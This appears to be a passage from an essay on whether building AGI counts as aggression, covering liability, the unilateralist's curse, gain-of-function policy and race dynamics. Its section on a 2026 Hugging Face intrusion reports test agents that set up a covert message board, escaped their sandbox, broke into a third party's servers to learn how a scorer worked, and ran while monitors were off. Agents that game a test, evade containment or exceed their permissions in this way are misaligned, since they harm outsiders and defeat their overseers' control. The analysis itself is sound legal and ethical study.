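The LessWrong post *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* doesn't use any of these definitions. Its author wrote it in spring 2023, soon after Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had raised the bombing of AI data centres in a TIME editorial. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. The argument has three premises:

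1. Building AGI probably carries a real risk of human extinction, and most people would consider that enough to make it an act of aggression.
2. Even if the system is safe, it will transform the world according to its makers' values, in ways that many people don't want.
3. People, institutions and nuclear-armed states may therefore go to extremes to stop it.

The author supports the first premise by comparing AGI to a bet. You may risk your own life to make a fortune, but if you also stake mine, I get a say. This explains well why the bet wrongs me, but it doesn't show that the bet is aggression. The author also calls the danger a negative externality, the economists' term for a harm that falls on someone outside a transaction, and the usual remedy for that is a tax. In criminal law, a person who bets my life without wanting to hurt me has endangered me recklessly. Even if most people would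 call this aggression, that would only show how they use the word.

The distinction may matter little to the person whose life is at risk. The danger seems about as bad for her either way, and she may even be allowed to do the same things to stop it, since a reckless person might also become liable to defensive harm. But in that case his recklessness explains why she may resist, and calling him an aggressor adds nothing to the explanation.

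The second premise concerns *aligned* AGI, which does what its makers want. The author thinks that whoever builds it will be able to spread their values perfectly. The makers could be an authoritarian state, a company with rules written to serve its profits, or a kind person with blind spots. Suppose you are about to switch on such a system. One at a time, each of the world's eight billion people hears what will happen and gets a gun, with permission to shoot you if they object. The author guesses that someone would shoot you before the hundredth person's turn.

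The thought experiment illustrates how much people's values differ, but it doesn't distinguish an attack on those values from an ordinary change that some people hate. You may well be dead before the eight-billionth person, but you probably would be too if you were about to legalise divorce. Among that many people, with no penalty for murder, someone would be willing to shoot almost anyone for almost any reason.

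The second premise contains a stronger argument. A country occupied by an army can claim to have been invaded, even if the army kills nobody and governs well, but a religion that loses its followers to a more appealing one cannot. Some people in the LessWrong discussion assumed that the first aligned AGI would have to stop everyone else from building a rival, and one of them remarked that others would see using it as an act of war. If a developer planned to take control of the world, it would be fair to call that aggression, because the developer would be seeking power over people who had refused to give it. The word therefore fits a developer planning conquest with a safe AGI better than a careless company with a dangerous one. Few developers would admit to planning conquest, and wanting to build a very useful product isn't evidence of such a plan.

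The third premise is a plausible prediction. The author notes that people already argued for racing ahead so that China wouldn't get there first, and expects similar arguments on the other side. But people have also responded violently to vaccination, religious tolerance and votes for women, so a hostile response doesn't show that anyone provoked it wrongfully. It does show that a developer may be imposing a second risk on everybody, that of a war over the technology. A developer who can foresee this risk has to take it into account, although whoever starts the war will bear most of the blame.

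The author concludes that nobody should build AGI and that researchers should work on specialised tools, which leave people to choose the goals. A reader can accept this advice because of the extinction risk alone.

### Was industrialisation aggression too?

The commenter who raised industrialisation in reply to the post granted that it might in some sense have been an act of aggression, but thought that treating it as one could have been counterproductive, because technological progress has improved people's lives so much. The commenter also valued a liberal society where people may build and sell technologies as long as they obey the law, and argued that if Google builds an AGI that does only what Google wants, someone else can sell one that does what the customer wants, and customers will buy that one.

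This is a serious objection to the second premise. A rule that let displaced weavers treat factory owners as attackers would have been a disaster for the weavers' grandchildren. The appeal to law is weaker. A legislature may never have considered an activity that no statute forbids, and one country's legislature can't give permission on behalf of everyone the technology might kill.

Defenders of the post can argue that an AGI might improve and copy itself much faster than a legislature can act, whereas industrialisation took generations, which gave workers time to organise and parliaments time to pass factory laws. The objector accepted that the answer depends on speed, and thought that anyone making a general case against AGI probably had to argue for a fast takeoff, a very rapid jump in AI abilities. The post's author largely agreed, conceding that a slower takeoff would make the situation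 less dramatic.

They can also point out that some mistakes are irreversible, and that nobody can undo an extinction the way a town can clean up a river its factory polluted. The difference is one of degree, since the warming from burning coal will outlast the factories. The objector did not oppose all delay, and wrote in the same exchange that small improvements in governance could easily make up for the losses from a six-month slowdown, but that only a danger of catastrophic or irreversible harm could justify a ten-year one. The extinction risk in the first premise is that kind of danger, so the two sides were closer than the word "aggression" makes them seem.

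The author replied with a worry about concentrated power. Armies have always depended on soldiers who can lose faith in their leaders and mutiny, which limits what any ruler can do. An army or workforce of perfectly obedient AIs would remove that limit. The steam engine didn't, so comparing AI to industrialisation doesn't resolve this worry. Competition between developers might, as long as several of them stay roughly level. Another commenter doubted that they would, because one system could suddenly pull ahead of the rest.

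Another commenter distinguished inventing a technology from using it. The commenter argued that Marie Curie isn't to blame for the atomic bomb, nor the Wright brothers for air raids, so any aggression lies with whoever builds the robot army. The distinction is sound for a scientist who publishes a discovery, but it is a weaker defense for a company that can hurt outsiders while it is still testing, as one did in July 2026.

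### The Hugging Face intrusion

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several of its models could hack, using an evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent, a copy of a model working alone on a task, was supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards it uses in its public products so it could measure what the models were capable of.

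Some of the 898 tasks seem to have been impossible. There were 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, a service OpenAI used to supply software to the sandboxes, and that a flaw in it gave them access to the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

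*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents could already produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the test's scorer would check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some realised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway, while OpenAI quotes others that refused because it was "clearly unethical". Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote the report. They had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the enormous record. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled earlier warnings, so the account of those is OpenAI's own.

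In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet. On June 27, staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after Artifactory had crashed, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken it over with administrator privileges. It spent two days fixing the vulnerabilities it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7. The next day, the agents got out again by a route OpenAI hadn't known existed.

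#### Aggressor

OpenAI doesn't look like an aggressor. It wanted the agents to stay in their sandboxes, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reported in August that no court had yet considered how to establish intent when an AI program breaks into a computer without a human directing it.

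In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI, and how the case differed from the Morris Worm, another experiment that escaped. The cases differ in what the people responsible intended. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released his worm in 1988 so that it would spread to computers he had no right to use. He didn't mean to crash them, but an appeals court held that this was no defence, because he had meant to get in. OpenAI's staff meant the agents to stay out of other people's computers.

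Schneier also said that if a Chinese company's model had done the same thing, it would have caused an international crisis. He is probably right about the politics, but a private company's test that escapes and copies some files isn't a state's use of armed force, whichever country the company is in. The better question is whether the company's government knew about the danger and took reasonable steps to prevent it, as the cross-border rule requires.

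If the agents were the aggressors, OpenAI might have to answer for them without having attacked anyone itself. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, compares the agents to a nightclub's bouncer. The club owes compensation if he breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to beat up a romantic rival. The agents were doing their job, since they were pursuing the test score that OpenAI had told them to get. The law doesn't currently treat AI systems as employees, but Weil thinks OpenAI would be liable if it did.

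Before it knew who had sent the agents, Hugging Face was still entitled to lock them out and revoke the stolen credentials, just as the islanders could cut the power on a blameless technician.

#### Negligent or reckless

Weil thought negligence would be hard to prove, because OpenAI had trained its models not to behave like this and had isolated them, and removing some safeguards for a test isn't obviously unreasonable. But he was writing in July, a month before the technical report, which makes the case for negligence much stronger because it shows several chances to stop. OpenAI also admits that it wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on these tests. That was careless, since OpenAI estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

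Recklessness requires more, because somebody must have known about the risk and taken it anyway. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the blogger seldo points to the paper that introduced ExploitGym in May, which has some co-authors at OpenAI. In its tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 "flags", data that prove a hack succeeded, but 90 didn't count because the model had used a vulnerability other than the assigned one. That is some warning that agents stray, but using the wrong vulnerability to break into an assigned target is very different from breaking into a third party's systems.

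The decision to resume on July 7 is better evidence. By then OpenAI had found that agents in this evaluation had seized control of a system outside their sandboxes. But it had fixed the flaws it knew about, and it says the leaders in charge of the response didn't understand that the agents were communicating, although staff had noticed the message board in June. American courts have sometimes treated a company as knowing everything its employees collectively know, but they are more reluctant to find intent by combining what different employees knew. On the published facts, OpenAI was negligent, and it may have been reckless if the people who restarted the tests understood what had happened two days earlier.

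#### Unlucky

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That makes it hard to accept the description of the circumstances in OpenAI's technical report as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is close to a plea of bad luck. Most of the incidents, which OpenAI counted itself, may have been trivial, but an event that happens 80 times isn't rare. The company was lucky in one way, because the agents were trying only to pass a test. Weil points out that this narrow aim was the only barrier that held once they were loose.

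### What follows from each label

The answer to "who may respond, and how?" depends on which wrong a developer has committed. These are the usual answers:

| Label | What has to be true | Who may respond, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Someone attacks, or overtly and imminently threatens to | The victim or a defender may use proportionate force, without waiting for a court |
| Recklessness | Someone knowingly takes a serious, unjustified risk with other people's safety | The state may prosecute, and a court may order the conduct to stop |
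| Externality | Someone's activity imposes costs that he doesn't pay | A government may tax the activity or require insurance, and victims may sue, but it may continue if he pays |
| Domination | Someone has power over others that they can't control | The public may put the power under control, for example by licensing and inspection, even if he has never used it |
| Usurpation of a public decision | Someone makes a choice that belongs to the public | The proper body may take the decision back, and then permit or forbid the project |

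Plaintiffs suing OpenAI use several of these labels. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, accuses the company of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that Florida's attorney general calls OpenAI's product "reckless, unacceptably risky" and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

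California's suit relies partly on the doctrine of public nuisance, which covers conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state must persuade the court that the potential harm outweighs the social value of the tests, and no court has ruled on the claim. OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

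If California wins, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests to prevent future break-ins, without anyone deciding that the company attacked or even meant to endanger anybody. So people who want to stop a dangerous project don't need to prove aggression. Whether imposing risk counts as aggression makes a practical difference mainly where no court or regulator can act in time, and there the argument is about defensive harm.

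Externality is the mildest of the five labels and suits the Hugging Face break-in fairly well, since the victim can calculate the cleanup cost and bill for it. Weil would make this easier with *strict liability*, the rule that people who keep wild animals or use explosives must pay for any resulting damage, however careful they were. Charging for the damage works much less well for a catastrophe, because a bill that a developer could never pay doesn't deter it, and insurers won't cover the largest risks. Weil suggests that when a smaller accident occurs, courts should add punitive damages in proportion to the uninsurable disaster that the same conduct might have caused. The developer would then at least pay something for the risk before a catastrophe happens.

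Recklessness describes the island company better, but prosecutors may lack a suitable offence. Endangerment statutes cover risks of death and injury, which a break-in like the one at Hugging Face doesn't create. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, identifies a possible gap in the hacking law of 1990, namely whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do real damage to computers. A prosecution would also depend on what particular people knew, so it would do little about a company that had honestly convinced itself the risk was small.

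Domination and usurpation don't depend on anyone's state of mind or require much danger. If the islanders object to domination, meaning the company's unchecked power over them, a safer machine won't satisfy them, but an inspector who can switch it off might. If they object to usurpation, because the decision belonged to the island, a council vote may satisfy them, even if the council votes to run the same machine. An islander who believes she is under attack has no reason to accept that result, because her neighbours can't vote away her right to defend herself.

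## When several developers can each act alone

So far the island has had only one company. Suppose instead that five companies each own a machine, that none can stop the others, and that all five care only about the islanders. Each studies the project on its own and will go ahead if it thinks the islanders would gain on balance. Five companies are more dangerous than one, even if all are careful and well-meaning, because the project starts if any one of them overrates it.

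Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It is the tendency of a harmful project to go ahead when any one of several well-meaning agents can start it alone. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth wins and has probably paid too much. But an overoptimistic bidder loses her own money, whereas the company's mistake harms the islanders.

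### How the odds grow

To see how large the effect is, suppose that leaving the machines off is worth zero and running the project is really worth −1. Each company's estimate is the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are therefore right on average, and about two-thirds of them fall within one unit of the true value. A company goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1. That happens about 16% of the time.

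With *N* companies, a true value of *V*, and independent errors, the chance that at least one company goes ahead is 1 − F(−*V*)^*N*, where F(*x*) is the chance that an error is below *x*. Here F(1) is 0.841, so the chance is 1 − 0.841^5, or about 58%, for five companies, about 82% for ten, and about 97% for twenty. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead.

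Requiring all five companies to agree creates the opposite problem, because any one of them can block a good project by mistake. If the project is really worth +1, each company has a 16% chance of wrongly refusing, so the rule blocks the project about 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. An islander's veto could block a good project in the same way.

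| Rule for five companies | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) fails to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may start | 58% | 0.01% |
| One chosen company decides | 16% | 16% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

Majority rule does best overall because the middle estimate decides, so the group gets the wrong answer only when there are three large errors in the same direction. But if the harm is the death of everyone on the island, the islanders may sensibly prefer a rule that blocks more good projects to one that lets through 3% of the bad ones.

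The figures also depend on the companies' errors being independent. Companies that hire from the same universities and rely on the same safety tests will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, five companies would be no more dangerous than one, but a vote among them would be no safer than one company deciding alone. A shared bias is worse. If all five overrate the project by one unit, perhaps because they would all profit from it, each has a 50% chance of approving the harmful project. At least one then goes ahead about 97% of the time, and a majority approves it half the time. A vote among developers therefore protects well against one company's overestimate but poorly against a bias they all share.

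### Giving way to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* for people who are acting for the common good when any member of a group can start or spoil a project alone. Each person should become less likely to act alone, by enough that the unilateralist's curse could be expected to disappear if everyone did the same. The paper offers three ways to do this.

The simplest approach is for the five companies to share their data and reasoning, which may lead them to agree. But talking takes time, people who have heard the same arguments still disagree, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous act, as when scientists are deciding whether to reveal how to make a pathogen more infectious.

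A company can also correct its own estimate without speaking to anyone. Its decision makes a difference only if the other four refuse, so it should ask what it would think of the project if it knew they had. Four informed refusals would be good evidence that its estimate was too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious agents should be when the true values of projects also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. With four companies, using this threshold cuts the chance that someone runs the harmful project from about 50% to 9%, and the good project still goes ahead about 94% of the time. Real companies can't place the value of a machine on such a scale, as Bostrom and colleagues more or less concede, but they can still ask what the others'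 refusals would imply about their own estimate.

Finally, a company can keep its opinion and let the group decide, or in the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought." Even a rule that the tallest person decides would help, since it replaces the most optimistic judgement with an arbitrary one. It would be better for companies to follow existing laws and customs, or to hold a majority vote among those able to act and abide by it. If they can't hold a vote, each could try to imagine the result. American microbiologists deferred to the group in a similar way in 1974, when they stopped work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

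Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of limiting the vote to those able to act. People who thought the project was a bad idea may never have built a machine, so they have no vote. This could matter a great deal in AI, because the people most worried about the technology had the most reason not to found a company to build it. The paper leaves open whether everyone affected should have a vote, which is partly a question about authority.

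### Mavericks and institutions

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society often deals with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for testing, even if more cautious rivals wouldn't, because later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Markets depend on entrepreneurs who try things that most people think are worthless, and it is good that these entrepreneurs try even though most of them are wrong.

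Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where these protections are missing. He gives three cases: small chances of enormous harm, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies that nobody has learned to regulate. Leaded petrol did great damage partly because governments in the 1920s were badly equipped to control pollution. Armstrong thought that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would fit all three cases. His view seems right about the island too, because nobody could catch the company's mistake at a later stage, the way a bad drug can be caught in its next trial.

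A stronger objection comes from history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, lists people who did a great deal of good by acting without general approval, including Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis. Bostrom and colleagues partly concede the point, admitting that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle throughout history would have made things better. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against it.

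They reply that the curse can be real even if it has done good on balance. If fear, loyalty and punishment already hold people back too much, the curse may bring the amount of independent action closer to what it should be. They also suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. People who admire mavericks rarely mention Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm, and whose rabbits became a major pest.

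The heroes in the essay are also poor models for the island company. The principle is meant for someone outvoted by people who are honestly trying to work out what is best for everyone, and Schindler and Tubman weren't in that situation. A commenter on the essay made a similar point about the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret. Schindler and Tubman also took great risks themselves to protect others, while the company would put a million people at risk on its own judgement. And the historical record contains only survivable mistakes, so it can't include the one the islanders fear most, which would kill everyone. History is therefore a good reason not to make conformity a general rule, but a weak reason to trust a lone developer with everyone's life.

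The essay's author accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but says that people in those areas already understand the dangers and that well-meaning unilateralists play at most a minor part. Bird flu research is a good test of that claim.

### Bird flu in the laboratory

In 2011 two research groups, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely spreads between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which mutations to watch for. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape from a laboratory, or that someone might use the published methods to make a weapon.

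In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out the details. The next month, leading flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in such experiments. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that year, and the pause ended in January 2013.

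We don't need to assume that either team meant harm. Both had a public-health reason for the work, and the US government had helped to pay for it. The fact that two separate teams judged the experiment worthwhile is weak evidence that they were right unless we know how many other laboratories considered it and decided against it, and scientists don't publish papers about experiments they chose not to do.

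The board's vote was the kind of group decision that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, but it came after the viruses existed, so it could reduce the danger from the published methods but not the danger of having made the viruses. Armstrong makes a related complaint that the researchers relied on internal checks and on colleagues with similar priorities to review safety. Such reviews may work for ordinary science, but nobody had designed them for a small chance of a pandemic.

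American policy has since become much stricter. In July, the United States Government (2026) replaced its earlier guidelines with a policy that bans federal money for *dangerous gain-of-function research*. This means work that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a biological agent more transmissible, helping it to infect new hosts, or bringing an extinct one back. Researchers may do work that could fall into this class if an independent board is satisfied that it won't. Those who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

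The ban took effect in stages. An executive order had already suspended much of the research in May 2025. That June, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency issued an update on terminating or suspending such projects. The new policy gave funding agencies 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. It keeps the 2025 suspension in force until both the guidance and the review board are in place.

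The policy has two large gaps. It governs federally funded work, and according to a footnote, only further legislation could stop everyone in the United States from doing the research. Purely computational research, such as designing a virus on a computer, also stays legal unless it involves countries or people on a list of concern. The US government can refuse to fund an experiment abroad but can't forbid one that another country funds. Bostrom and colleagues warn that when everyone defers to national law, the curse applies among countries instead, and the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it.

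The ban might also be the mistake. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology thinks the categories are so broad that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer would rather spend money on safer laboratories and better training. Each additional approval a study needs also makes it more likely that valuable research will be blocked. If a university committee, the independent board and the funding agency each had an independent 16% chance of stopping a valuable study, together they would block about 40% of such studies. Some of those studies might have led to a vaccine. Wrongly blocking a study is still easier to accept than wrongly approving a dangerous one, because researchers can apply again with a safer design, but nobody can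 recall a virus that has begun to spread.

### "Someone worse will"

The curse assumes that it doesn't matter who runs the project. AI developers usually deny this when they defend their work, saying that if they didn't build the technology, someone worse would. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat reasoned similarly in 1939. He had noticed that splitting uranium might start a chain reaction and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which Bostrom et al. say set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

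The defence can mean that building makes no difference, that it makes things better, or that the developer is forced to build. People often treat these as one claim, but the first two contradict each other.

#### It makes no difference

Suppose a second company on the island will run its machine whatever the first one does. The first company might say that the islanders will face the danger anyway, so it does no harm by going ahead.

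Derek Parfit discussed a simpler version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. Likewise, the two companies together endanger the islanders, who would be safe if both held back.

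In a 1975 paper, Jonathan Glover attacked the related excuse that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Every bandit takes one bean from every bowl, which leaves the villagers with no lunch. Each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, because no villager would notice the loss of a single bean. Glover proposed counting each bandit's share as a fraction of the total harm. A laboratory makes the same excuse as the bandits when it says its own work speeds up the race only slightly.

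These arguments explain why the companies are to blame, but they are less helpful to a company that can't change the outcome. If its rival is certain to run an equally dangerous machine, holding back saves nobody. Glover, who cared mainly about consequences, was wary of people who refuse to take part only to keep themselves free of guilt. Someone who believes in a right against risk can reply that a hired killer still wrongs his victim even if another killer would otherwise have done the job. I think this is right about the killer, but a company that could reduce the danger by taking part would have a better justification than he does.

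In practice, developers are seldom in that position, because their rivals are rarely certain to act. If there is an 80% chance that the other company would run the same project instead, holding back still prevents 2,000 of the 10,000 expected deaths. More importantly, the rival will often act as well as the first company, rather than in its place. If both machines run, each with an independent 1% chance of killing everyone, the total risk is about 2%. The first company has added to the danger, and it may also have shown its rival that the machine works.

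#### It makes things better

This is the most serious version of the defence, and the closest to what Anthropic's chief executive has argued. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building the technology deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". SiliconANGLE reported that in January he spoke of empowering "good" actors to keep "bad" ones in check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he says it matters who the developers are because he thinks the danger depends heavily on how they train, test and restrain their systems, and he rejects the view that the odds are fixed.

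He is surely right that some developers are more careful than others, but "worse" has two meanings. A rival may be more likely to cause a catastrophe, or it may be equally careful and have worse plans for the world if it succeeds. An example in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) illustrates the difference. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it and threatening human survival. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. A government that regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction will go ahead, because a 10% chance of disaster is better than 20%.

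Someone who cares most about human survival would judge the choice differently. If China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, the risk from loss of control is 2% if the United States holds back and 10% if it goes ahead. Racing would reduce the risk of extinction only if the rival had more than a 50% chance of losing control. In the same interview with Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton reportedly said that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Even on a less extreme view, a government in this example is risking everyone's survival to protect its own position. People in third countries have particular reason to object, since they may not want to be ruled by either side.

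The curse also applies to the decision to join. Each developer has to estimate whether its own participation makes things better, and the one that overrates itself the most is the most likely to join. Five laboratories may each believe that they are the safest, but at most one of them can be right. Staff and investors may not correct a laboratory's mistake, because the staff chose to work there and the investors want it to continue. Rotblat's example shows that even a scrupulous person can misjudge a rival. A developer that defends its participation by claiming to make things better should therefore let outsiders check that claim.

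#### We have no choice

The weakest version of the argument is that competition forces developers to build. A company that slows down may lose customers, staff and investors, but these are consequences of a choice, and a factory owner isn't entitled to dump poison in the river just because clean disposal would put him out of business. A state that expects a rival to gain complete military dominance can more plausibly claim to be under duress.

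Whether even a state is forced to race depends on what it would do if its rival held back. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a *trust dilemma*, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Anyone who wants to race for military reasons has to assume that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. But a system that powerful would also give rivals a reason to attack the project before it is finished, make losing control disastrous, and let whoever controlled it overpower their own government. A state that takes these risks seriously should prefer that nobody build it.

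In their illustrative figures, two states that both hold back get 10 points each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p*, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so a state needs very little trust in its rival. But if winning alone were worth 9 points, the state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back, and if it were worth 12, the state should race regardless. So only people who agree that winning would be nearly as dangerous as losing will accept the argument, and a government that is confident it can control its own system may not agree.

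The more developers there are, the harder it is to trust that all of them will hold back. If each of four rivals has an independent 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is about 41%.

### Racing while calling for a slowdown

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out safeguards that the company must introduce as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development unilaterally if the safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

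The new rule is understandable, because if a careful company stops and careless ones don't, the world may lose the careful company's influence and gain only a little time. But if every developer adopted the rule, nobody would pause in a close race, since at most one developer can be significantly ahead of all the others. A close race is also when developers have the least time for safety work. A promise to pause if others did too would have been more useful, because it would give rivals a reason to pause.

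Seven months later, in his September essay, Amodei called for a joint slowdown to give work on preventing the risks time to keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so that they could check whether it keeps its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei's condition is that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. He also says that some kinds of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult.

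Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a product would do little to reduce the dangers of training and testing it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The political response was worse. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The companies were still raising money to build more capable systems, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

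A developer that keeps racing while calling for an agreement to reduce the risk isn't necessarily hypocritical, because wanting everyone to stop doesn't always commit a person to stopping first. Someone can campaign for higher taxes without sending the government extra money, and a state can work for mutual disarmament while keeping its weapons. Unlike someone who pays only the tax they owe, though, the developer endangers other people by imposing the very risk it wants to reduce. It is more like a factory owner who supports a ban on dumping poison in the river but keeps dumping it until the ban passes. His support for the law is welcome, but it doesn't excuse the dumping, and it may even count against him because it shows that he knows about the danger.

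The developer can answer that, unlike the factory owner, it makes things better by staying in business. This is the only version of the race defence that could justify continuing. If the claim is true, the developer may have good reason to stay in the race for now, but only to the extent that the benefit requires. A company that stays at the frontier to study dangerous systems and influence its rivals has no excuse for pushing the frontier forward when it could do the same work by keeping level. And if it says that its rivals are reckless, it should be able to point to precautions, verified by outsiders, that it takes and they don't.

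The company also has to do what it can to bring the agreement about. A general statement that the industry should slow down is weak evidence that it is doing so, because the company gives up nothing by making it and no rival can rely on it. The company could announce a specific limit that it will observe as soon as certain named rivals accept the same one, and let the evaluators report whether it does. Where competition law forbids such a deal, it could ask the government for permission and publish the request. In November Amodei followed his first essay with proposed principles for legislation and a list of voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them, which is at least a step in this direction.

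Any one participant may be able to spoil a joint slowdown. If five developers must all agree to a worthwhile slowdown, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it would do more harm than good, the agreement fails 58% of the time. So developers shouldn't insist on unanimity where a smaller group would do. If three leading companies are a year ahead of everyone else, they could slow down for several months without losing their lead, whatever the others decide. Amodei's condition about China would allow this if the lead is large enough. A developer that says it can't slow down alone, and won't until everyone does, lets any one rival block its slowdown.

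## Who has the authority to permit the risk

Amodei's plan for a joint slowdown would leave AI companies and a few governments to decide how much danger everyone else faces. A deal among the five island companies would have the same defect, since none of them has asked the islanders. Asking each islander for consent raises Hansson's veto dilemma. The usual alternative is *collective authorisation*, which means permitting a risk through a recognised group procedure, such as a vote or a law, instead of through each person's consent.

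### The argument for asking everyone

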